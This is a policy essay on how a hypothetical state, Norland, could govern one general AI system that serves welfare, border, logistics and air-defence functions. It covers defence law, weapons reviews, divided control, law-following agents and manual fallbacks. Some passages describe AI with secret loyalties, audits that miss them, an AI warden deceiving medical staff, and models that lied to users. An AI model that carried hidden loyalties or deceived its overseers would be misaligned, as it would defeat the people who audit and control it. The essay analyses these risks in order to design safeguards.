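Congress may soon turn parts of Directive 3000.09 into law through the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the stricter Senate text. It would require that operators can supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system records how it selected targets. It would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing nuclear targets. It would also create a central record of failures and near misses. The office responsible for realistic testing would get more work, although the Pentagon asked to cut that office's budget by two thirds.

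The House passed its own version on July 22 by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that it includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, and that a Senate vote to begin debate failed on July 14. On autonomous weapons, the House text would only require the Pentagon to update its policy within a year and preserve human command responsibility.

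None of these provisions was law in early December 2026. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that work on a joint text was still under way in late November. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president could create the proposed Autonomous Warfare Command without the bill. The Senate would still have to confirm its commander.

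The bills also encourage wider use of AI. The contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) includes a section on using AI agents "at scale and speed", followed immediately by one on security standards for those agents. MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027* describes a House plan to put new models on the Pentagon's AI platforms faster. Other Senate sections concern competition in AI procurement and alternative models for the department's generative AI platform. These sections could reduce dependence on one supplier, but a department that buys from several companies can still give one model too many functions.

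On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It covers how companies govern themselves and does not determine how many functions a government may give to their models. A supplier's contract can impose stricter limits, as Anthropic's did, but only while the contract lasts.

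### Weapons reviews and model updates

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States hasn't, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

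A reviewer asks, among other things, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a military target and limit its effects. For Norland's air defence, the answer depends on test results. A classifier that mistook one airliner in 100 for a missile might be acceptable over an empty sea in wartime, but not near an airport. The reviewer therefore needs the error rates and test conditions as well as the manual.

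It is less certain whether the target recommendation software needs a review. It isn't a weapon, but "means or method of warfare" is a broad phrase that plausibly covers software that shapes what an army attacks, so Norland should review it.

The treaty doesn't mention software updates, but the International Committee of the Red Cross advised states in a 2006 guide to review a weapon again after modifying it.

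The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* describes a Pentagon memorandum on weapons that shoot down drones. Under the memorandum, the armed services won't repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, and legal reviews should generally be finished within 10 days. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the defence secretary reissued the guidance on November 10, so these details may have changed. Skipping a repeat review makes sense when the only change is a new mounting bracket, but nobody knows whether a change to a general model is material until testers have compared the versions.

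Norland can make that comparison easily by running the old and new versions on the same stored radar tracks. Testers don't need to know the right answers, because they are only looking for differences. If the versions agree on every one of 30,000 tracks, the 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence that they disagree on fewer than 1 in 10,000 similar ones. Agreement doesn't show that either version is right, so this comparison can't replace the original tests.

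| Change in air defence | New legal review? |
|---|---|
| Security fix, with identical results on all stored tracks | No |
| Update that labels any friendly or civilian track as hostile for the first time | Yes |
| New underlying model | Yes |
| Use in a new region or against a new type of target | Yes |
| Access to new data that affects the choice of target | Yes |
| Authority to fire without an officer's approval | Yes |

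Directive 3000.09 has a similar rule for weapons that need senior approval. A modified weapon needs another approval if it differs substantially from the approved one, for example in its algorithms, missions or intended targets.

With one general system, an update made for the welfare ministry also changes the model used in air defence. If the system were updated twelve times a year, Norland's lawyers would have to check twelve times whether a weapons review was due. If each check led to a 10-day review, they would spend 120 days a year on reviews. A separate radar classifier would need a check only when somebody changed it.

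### Promises between states

The United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student study for the UN's disarmament research institute, lists Britain, Canada, Japan and all EU members among the states that endorsed it. Under the declaration, states should make military AI auditable by their own defence staff and give each capability explicit, well-defined uses. The provision on defined uses is the closest thing in any of these texts to a limit on generality. But the declaration isn't binding, and Norland could satisfy it on paper by listing six uses.

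Support for such promises has weakened. Grantland and colleagues report that only 35 of 85 countries signed the final text of a February 2026 summit on military AI, and that neither the United States nor China did.

The UN General Assembly adopted two relevant resolutions in December 2024, neither of which binds states. One affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. The other, on autonomous weapons, passed by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions and led to further consultations.

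The latest talks on weapons that choose their own targets ended in Geneva in November 2026 without a ban. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028* reports, drawing on Reuters and other news organisations, that the 128 countries in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, after some rejected the word "negotiate". Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding text. Every member has to agree to the result, so one country can block it. Even a strong treaty on these weapons probably wouldn't cover Norland's logistics system, which could still send munitions to the border after a false alarm.

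The United States and China have made a little progress on managing crises. In November 2024 their presidents agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, with another exchange due by November. A call through such a channel might stop a misunderstanding like the one over Norland's fuel convoys, but only if officials already knew that their own AI had caused it.

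### China's rules

China's published rules mainly concern civilian AI. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public, so a ministry's internal system largely falls outside them. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 does bind state bodies, which may process personal data only within their legal powers and as far as their duties require. A Chinese welfare office would therefore need a legal basis for reading travel records, though citizens have few independent courts or journalists to help them enforce that requirement.

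China's October 2025 guidelines for large models in government treat AI as an assistant to officials and tell departments to keep state secrets out of models that aren't cleared for them. That should separate some military and civilian work. But the guidelines also encourage sharing models, which would let one flaw reach more offices. In 2021, China submitted a position paper to the Geneva talks calling for human control of military AI, but it has published no detailed equivalent of US Directive 3000.09.

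### Risks that no rule reaches

None of these rules limits how many functions a state may give to one AI system. The AI Act has a related category for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", but a model usually enters it because of its capabilities, which the Act presumes from the computing power used in training. A less capable model could therefore run every ministry in Norland without falling into that category.

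| Risk | Nearest rule | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One update disables several functions | AI Act duties for each high-risk use | How many functions share the model |
| A false alarm moves supplies to the border | Directive 3000.09 | Systems that aren't weapons |
| An agent gains access to more functions over time | Privacy law | Tools, authority and military data |
| A neighbour mistakes a civilian upgrade for a military one | The US-China dialogue | Other states, and any duty to disclose |
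| One administrator can instruct all six functions | General law on public office | The design that makes this possible |

Norland could satisfy every rule for each function and still have a system that nobody had assessed as a whole. The welfare ministry would file its rights assessment, the army's lawyers would review the air defence model, and the privacy regulator would approve each transfer of data. None of them would have to consider what happens if all six functions stop at once. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires many public bodies to prepare for outages and supplier failures, but exempts those that work in defence, national security and policing.

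Law can deal with shared dependence, as it already does in finance. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to consider, before they sign a contract for an important function, whether they already depend too much on the same technology supplier or couldn't easily replace it. A bank in Norland would have to make that assessment before moving its payments to a new supplier, but the government could use one model to run its missiles, pensions and borders without a similar assessment.

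## Dividing control over the system

Where the law sets no limits, Norland's government has to build them into the system itself. Davidson and colleagues admit that a determined leader could remove many such safeguards. They still expect the safeguards to help, partly because some people would try to seize power only if they had an easy chance, and partly because other powerful people might resist the removal. A safeguard can also stop working without anyone removing it, so Norland needs a way to detect this.

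### Different suppliers and separate data

If Norland buys its critical functions from different suppliers, a bad update, a hidden loyalty or a broken contract affects fewer of them. The Pentagon did this with hardware from the 1960s to the 1980s, requiring that at least two plants be able to make its critical electronic components, according to *AI in Government: Resilience in an Era of AI Monoculture* (2025), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer prue. The post suggests a similar rule for AI chips, because most advanced AI runs on Nvidia's processors and one fault in them could stop several developers' models. It also warns that a contractor like Palantir, which builds models into many agencies' software, can become a shared dependency.

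A second supplier means another contract, another round of testing and another company to protect from spies. The two models may also be less independent than Norland expects, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The welfare ministry could test for this by running both models each month on several hundred claims that a panel has already decided. If both fail on the same claims, the second model is a poor check on the first, though it could still take over if the first supplier withdrew.

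Separating each office's data and permissions confines the effects of a false fraud flag, a malicious letter or an errant agent to one office. It also slows useful sharing, as in the flood. Because officials tend to add permissions over time, the ministry should test the separation by planting records of a few dozen invented claimants in its files. If border control's system recommends questioning one of them, data has leaked between the offices.

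### Limits on commands and changes

Davidson and colleagues describe two ways to stop one person from directing too many autonomous weapons. An army can keep its normal chain of command and give each junior officer a small group of weapons, so that a general who wants all of them must persuade many people. Or it can let a large group of weapons act together but require several people to approve the group's orders, with more approvals for a larger change of aim. Perhaps a court could also veto unlawful orders.

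Norland should apply the same limit to supplies, because a plotter who controls fuel can strand loyal troops. If it has four regional logistics officers, and each can direct supplies only within one region, stranding battalions in three regions would take three officers. The drawback is that no officer could quickly move fuel between regions during an invasion. If the limit fails, the order records will show one account sending instructions to several regions. Norland could also test the limit with an exercise in which an officer tries to take over the whole supply system.

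Nuclear weapons raise the same question, since in the United States the president alone can order a launch. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* notes that members of Congress have proposed requiring more than one person to authorize a first use, and that some other nuclear states already require this. The usual objection is that a second approval takes time, which matters a great deal when firing an interceptor but very little when moving a brigade's fuel.

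More tentatively, Davidson and colleagues suggest banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could respond to an uprising. Norland would have to decide whether the ban covers a hijacked airliner flown by a citizen.

Changes to the system also need a limit, so Norland could require both the welfare ministry and the national audit office to approve any new model version, standing instruction or permission. Two officials in the same ministry would be a weaker check, because one minister can dismiss them both. Needing two approvals will delay security fixes, so each institution should keep someone on call to review them. Norland could let either institution reduce the system's authority or switch it off without the other's approval.

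To detect changes that bypass this process, engineers can compute a digital fingerprint of the approved model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. Each institution can keep a copy and check it against the running system every night. Engineers also need to fingerprint the standing instructions and permissions, since an administrator can change those without touching the weights. The fingerprint can't show whether the audit office examines the changes it approves. The government could test this by submitting some harmful changes. If the audit office approves nine out of ten, its review delays changes but gives Norland very little protection.

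### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should serve the people they work for only within the law. Such an agent would refuse unlawful orders and would also refuse to use unlawful means to carry out lawful ones. The proposal is aimed at future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, especially those that governments use. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies the proposal's central innovation as giving agents legal duties without making them legal persons with full rights.

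The main argument is that punishment works badly on AI. A human official who breaks the law may fear prison, a lawsuit or disgrace, but an AI agent faces none of these. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a US prison warden who punishes a prisoner by secretly having his medicine withheld, which permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden. If an AI warden deceived the medical staff into withholding the medicine, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the software isn't a legal person, the staff acted innocently and the state may be immune. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that few of the scholars present disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

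O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want governments to require a minimum score on a test of law-following before an agent can take a sensitive government role. Courts could also cancel orders issued by agents that don't follow the law. The proposal doesn't require perfect obedience to every statute, because respecting the constitution matters far more than never breaking a minor traffic rule.

According to Lawfare, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But a model that answers exam questions correctly won't necessarily refuse a minister, and the workshop's participants pointed out that results often don't carry over from one country's law to another's. Norland would have to write its own test in its own language.

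That test should also measure how often the agent refuses lawful orders. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and the agent refuses 99% of unlawful orders and 1% of lawful ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it would refuse about 100 lawful ones and one unlawful one. Officers would soon treat every refusal as a malfunction and demand a way round it. For even half the refusals to be justified, the agent would have to refuse no more than about one lawful order in 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that would take 30,000 lawful orders with no refusals.

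Once the system is in use, auditors should count how often officers override a refusal and how often they reword an order until the agent accepts it. A rise in either number would mean the safeguard is failing. The testing takes time, which could stop a government from adopting AI quickly enough. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal. They are optimistic that careful design can solve the problem but haven't yet shown how.

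### Who interprets the law in a crisis

Suppose Norland's prime minister declares an emergency at 11 p.m. and orders the border system to stop 400 named people from leaving the country. The attorney general has written an opinion that the order is lawful. Several of the 400 are opposition politicians, and no court sits until morning.

The agent could rely on its own reading of the law. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that this might lead it to very unorthodox conclusions, and that acting on them could destabilise the legal order. In Norland, the agent could close every border crossing, or open them all, because of one strange reading.

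They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, since that ties its decision to a human authority. The prediction would have to ignore improper influences, such as the chance that someone bribes the judge or that the president pardons everyone involved. But many questions about what a government may legally do never reach a court. If Norland has never had an emergency like this one, the agent has no close precedent to work from, and its prediction may be little more than its own opinion.

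The agent could also accept the attorney general's opinion. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require agents that sometimes refuse to follow those interpretations. Requiring Norland's agents to accept the government's reading would defeat much of the purpose, because they would still refuse a corrupt border guard but not a prime minister with a cooperative lawyer.

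Letting a judge decide also concentrates power. If a single judge could change how every agent interprets the law, one mistaken ruling would take effect in every office at once, and politicians would have a strong reason to pressure that judge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest first sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

Norland could keep three such judges on call. The border system would send them the 400 names and let those people travel until the judges answered, perhaps within six hours. Any foreign spies among the 400 might escape in that time. Parliament would also have to decide in advance what happens if the judges can't be reached. For orders against people inside the country, the safer rule is to treat no answer as a refusal. A missile approaching the capital requires the opposite rule, so parliament should settle in peacetime which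 orders an air defence officer may give without asking anyone. A plotter would try to describe the opposition as a foreign attack, so the exception should depend on what the system does, such as firing at an incoming missile, and not on what the government calls its target.

Even with a court available, somebody has to choose how the agent interprets statutes. The scholars in Lawfare's account asked whether it should follow their literal words or their purpose. They also warned that automatic compliance could strictly enforce rules that legislators never expected anyone to apply that way. Norland's 14-day deadline for reporting a change in income is one such rule. If 30% of its 600,000 benefit recipients have missed the deadline, an agent that enforced it to the letter could penalise 180,000 people. Norland should therefore require its agents to refuse unlawful orders, but should not tell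 them to punish every breach they find.

### Published rules, audits and open records

Developers already write documents describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's "model spec" and Anthropic's "constitution", and train the models to follow them. Norland could publish similar rules for each function. A claimant or an opposition politician could then point to a case where the system broke a rule. An administrator who wanted the system to favour the prime minister would have to change the rules in public or give the system instructions that contradict them.

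Publishing the rules also helps people look for loopholes, and the rules for target recommendation would reveal military secrets. Davidson and colleagues suggest showing the full military rules to several institutions and a redacted version to the public. They also want developers to publish how well their models follow the rules in tests, because good rules don't protect anyone if models follow them poorly.

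A secret loyalty has to be found by an audit, since published rules are no help against it. Auditors who can only question a model may well miss a hidden aim, so Davidson and colleagues want independent auditors to see the training data, the inside of the model and ideally the training code with its full history of edits. That access would expose the developer's most valuable secrets, and Norland, a country of eight million people, has little power to insist on it. Norland might do better by appointing auditors jointly with other governments that buy the same model.

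An audit that misses a hidden loyalty produces the same clean report as an audit of a model that has none. Norland can test how reliable clean reports are by paying another team to train hidden loyalties into some models and mixing these with ordinary ones for the auditors to examine. If the auditors find six out of ten of the loyalties and raise no false alarms, a clean report lowers an estimated 1% chance of a hidden loyalty only to about 0.4%.

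Open records help reveal misuse that looks innocent when each case is viewed alone, such as the benefit checks on people who signed a petition. Davidson and colleagues want legislators from all the major parties to receive information about who uses the most powerful systems and for what. Norland's courts should be able to demand this information too.

These records would contain tax returns and target lists, so they would attract spies and need expensive protection. They also come too late when a single action, such as a missile launch, can do the damage. To reveal missing entries, the system could number every action in sequence, and a parliamentary committee could ask for 50 records by randomly chosen number each month. If an office can't produce a record, somebody has deleted it or the system never made it.

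### Running welfare payments by hand for 30 days

A *fallback* is the people, procedures or simpler systems that take over a function when the AI is switched off. If Norland has none, its officials may keep running a system they no longer trust, because stopping it would leave people without money. Officials can use the other safeguards to detect a problem, but they need a fallback to act on what they find.

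In May 2021 a ransomware attack forced Ireland's health service to shut down its computers, and hospitals went back to paper. The service needed about four months to restore nearly all of its systems. Because outages can last this long, a 30-day plan is a minimum.

Suppose Norland pays benefits to 600,000 people each month. Most payments don't change from month to month, so staff wouldn't recalculate them. The ministry would keep an offline copy of the last three monthly payment files and ask the banks to repeat the latest one the ministry trusts. Staff would then handle only new work. Repeating the file would overpay some people whose income had risen, and the ministry should promise in advance to recover that money slowly or not at all. The figures in this table are invented.

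| Work during the 30 days | Cases | Minutes per case | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims | 20,000 | 45 | 15,000 |
| Changes in income, address or family | 40,000 | 15 | 10,000 |
| Urgent calls from people without money | 30,000 | 10 | 5,000 |
| Second checks on decisions | 6,000 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Total | | | 32,000 |

Thirty days contain about 22 working days. If each person does six hours of casework a day, that makes 132 hours each, and the ministry needs about 243 people at their desks. If 15% are ill or on leave, it needs 286 trained people.

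But suppose the ministry kept only 120 caseworkers after automation, to handle appeals. With the same absences, they could provide about 13,500 hours. After answering the urgent calls, they could decide about 11,300 of the 20,000 new claims if they did no second checks and made no changes to existing payments. Nearly 9,000 new claimants would be waiting at the end of the month.

The ministry therefore needs 166 people in reserve. Former caseworkers and tax clerks would be the best choice. Tax audits can wait a month, although the tax office could spare fewer clerks if its own AI had failed too. Training each reservist for four days a year would take 664 working days, or about three full-time jobs. This is a small cost for a state of Norland's size, but a finance minister looking for savings could easily cut the training after five years without a failure.

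The plan needs three kinds of drill. Every month, technicians should restore the payment file from the offline copy and send the banks a test version that moves no money. Every three months, one local office should work for a day without the AI, using printed rules and telephones that don't depend on its data centre. Once a year, everyone on the list should do a full day's real work by hand. If they finish only 70% of it, the table's estimates were too optimistic, and the ministry needs about 408 people instead of 286.

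Other functions need different fallbacks. Analysts can go back to recommending targets, and logistics officers can order fuel by telephone, though more slowly. Air defence crews have minutes at most to respond, so a general model there should have a narrow classifier running beside it, and officers should regularly practise using the classifier.

### One central project or several developers

A powerful state could also build its own AI in one central project. According to War on the Rocks, a commission advising the US Congress recommended in 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), wants public ownership because he thinks such a dangerous technology shouldn't be left to oligarchs. Public ownership would take control from company heads, but it could pass to the head of government unless the state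 also divided control within the project.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examined the choice in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people can. Davidson and Hadshar write that a single project would remove much of the pressure on Western companies to neglect safety in order to beat each other. They add that it could use the government's best security and would have fewer security systems to defend, which should make secrets easier to keep.

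Each advantage of a single central project has limits. China might respond by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the model, since a single project would be a very valuable target. Teams inside the project could still compete with each other. Competing companies have reasons to examine each other's systems and expose dangerous ones, but a single project would have no rival with the skill to do this.

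Davidson and Hadshar worry most that a single project would concentrate power. It wouldn't need to sell its best systems to stay ahead, so a few insiders could keep them for themselves. A government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models but later reverse that policy, whereas a company with rivals has to keep selling to survive. For a state that centralises anyway, Davidson and colleagues recommend oversight by legislative committees and courts, and perhaps a vote by the legislature on the project's top appointments. Forethought thinks one project would probably do more harm than good, but stresses that this is very uncertain.

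A critic in the online comments on *Should there be just one western AGI project?* compares each project to a draw from an urn that contains safe and dangerous AIs. If one dangerous AI is enough for a catastrophe, a state should draw as few times as possible. With a 5% risk per project and independent outcomes, one project carries a 5% risk, three carry 14% and six carry 26%. The critic also argues that having more projects can make theft more likely. An attacker might have a 50% chance of robbing one central project. Dividing the effort among three projects might lower the chance to 33% for each, but the chance of robbing at least one would be 70%. The critic invented these figures, and the 70% depends on the three defences failing independently.

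Davidson replied that one good project can also save the rest, for example by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to dangerous AI, or by showing that a safer method is commercially practical. Another reply was that a misaligned system with no rivals is more dangerous than one surrounded by powerful, well-behaved systems. The critic was less hopeful that competition would reward safety, and later pointed out that many customers, the critic included, had switched to more capable models that blatantly lied. Davidson accepted that evidence. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

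This dispute is about who trains the most advanced models, and Norland can't afford to train one. But it could set up a national agency that adapts an open model for all six functions. That would free Norland from foreign suppliers and put every function under one agency head. Norland might also join an international project and share control with other governments, an idea explored in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). Forethought describes much of that research as work in progress and doesn't plan to continue it.

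### Applying the safeguards to the four designs

Each design makes some safeguards easy and others nearly impossible.

| Safeguard | Separate narrow systems | One general system | One model in separate deployments | Several suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different suppliers | Up to six | None | None | Two for the general models, others for the narrow systems |
| Separate data and permissions | Built in | Given up | Built in, while links stay closed | Built in, while links stay closed |
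| Limit on one person's commands | Separate accounts in each office | A setting that a central administrator can change | Separate accounts in each office | Separate accounts in each office |
| Approval by two institutions | Many small decisions | A wrong approval can affect all six functions | One decision on the model, six on instructions | Separate decisions for each supplier |
| Refusing unlawful orders | Only the staff can refuse | One judgement for the whole state | The same judgement in every office | Two models that may disagree |
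| Published rules | Six technical specifications | One document for very different jobs | One for the model, with six supplements | One for each system |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Six small audits | One deep audit | One deep audit | Two deep audits and two small ones |
| Open records | Six archives | One archive that mixes civil and military secrets | Six archives | Six archives |
| Fallback staff after one fault | Usually one office | Up to six offices at once | Up to six offices at once | Usually one or two offices |

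Some safeguards also conflict. Each added supplier gives attackers another target, and whether this outweighs the benefit depends on what the attacker wants. A spy who wants the army's supply plans needs to break into only one company that holds them, so the plans are only as safe as the least secure of those companies. Norland should therefore avoid giving the same secrets to two suppliers. Somebody who wants to take over the whole state has to break into several companies, so each additional supplier makes a takeover harder.

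Open records can undo the separation of data. If parliament's committee copied the records of all six functions into one archive, it would create the shared pool of data that Norland tried to avoid, and a spy could find everything there. The committee should leave the records in each office and keep only their sequence numbers and fingerprints, which show whether anyone has tampered with the records.

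Thorough audits conflict with secrecy, because every auditor who sees the training code is another person whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe. Norland could have the auditors work at the developer's offices on computers that can't copy files. This would slow the auditors down and make them depend on the developer's equipment, so they should bring their own means of checking that they have the right version of the model.

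The rule that one institution can switch the system off also means that a prime minister whose orders the AI keeps refusing could cite an emergency to have it switched off and replaced with a more obedient model. Norland should therefore let one institution hand a function back to people, but require both institutions to approve any substitute AI. The prime minister would then have to give the refused orders to 286 trained caseworkers, any of whom could also refuse them or call a journalist.
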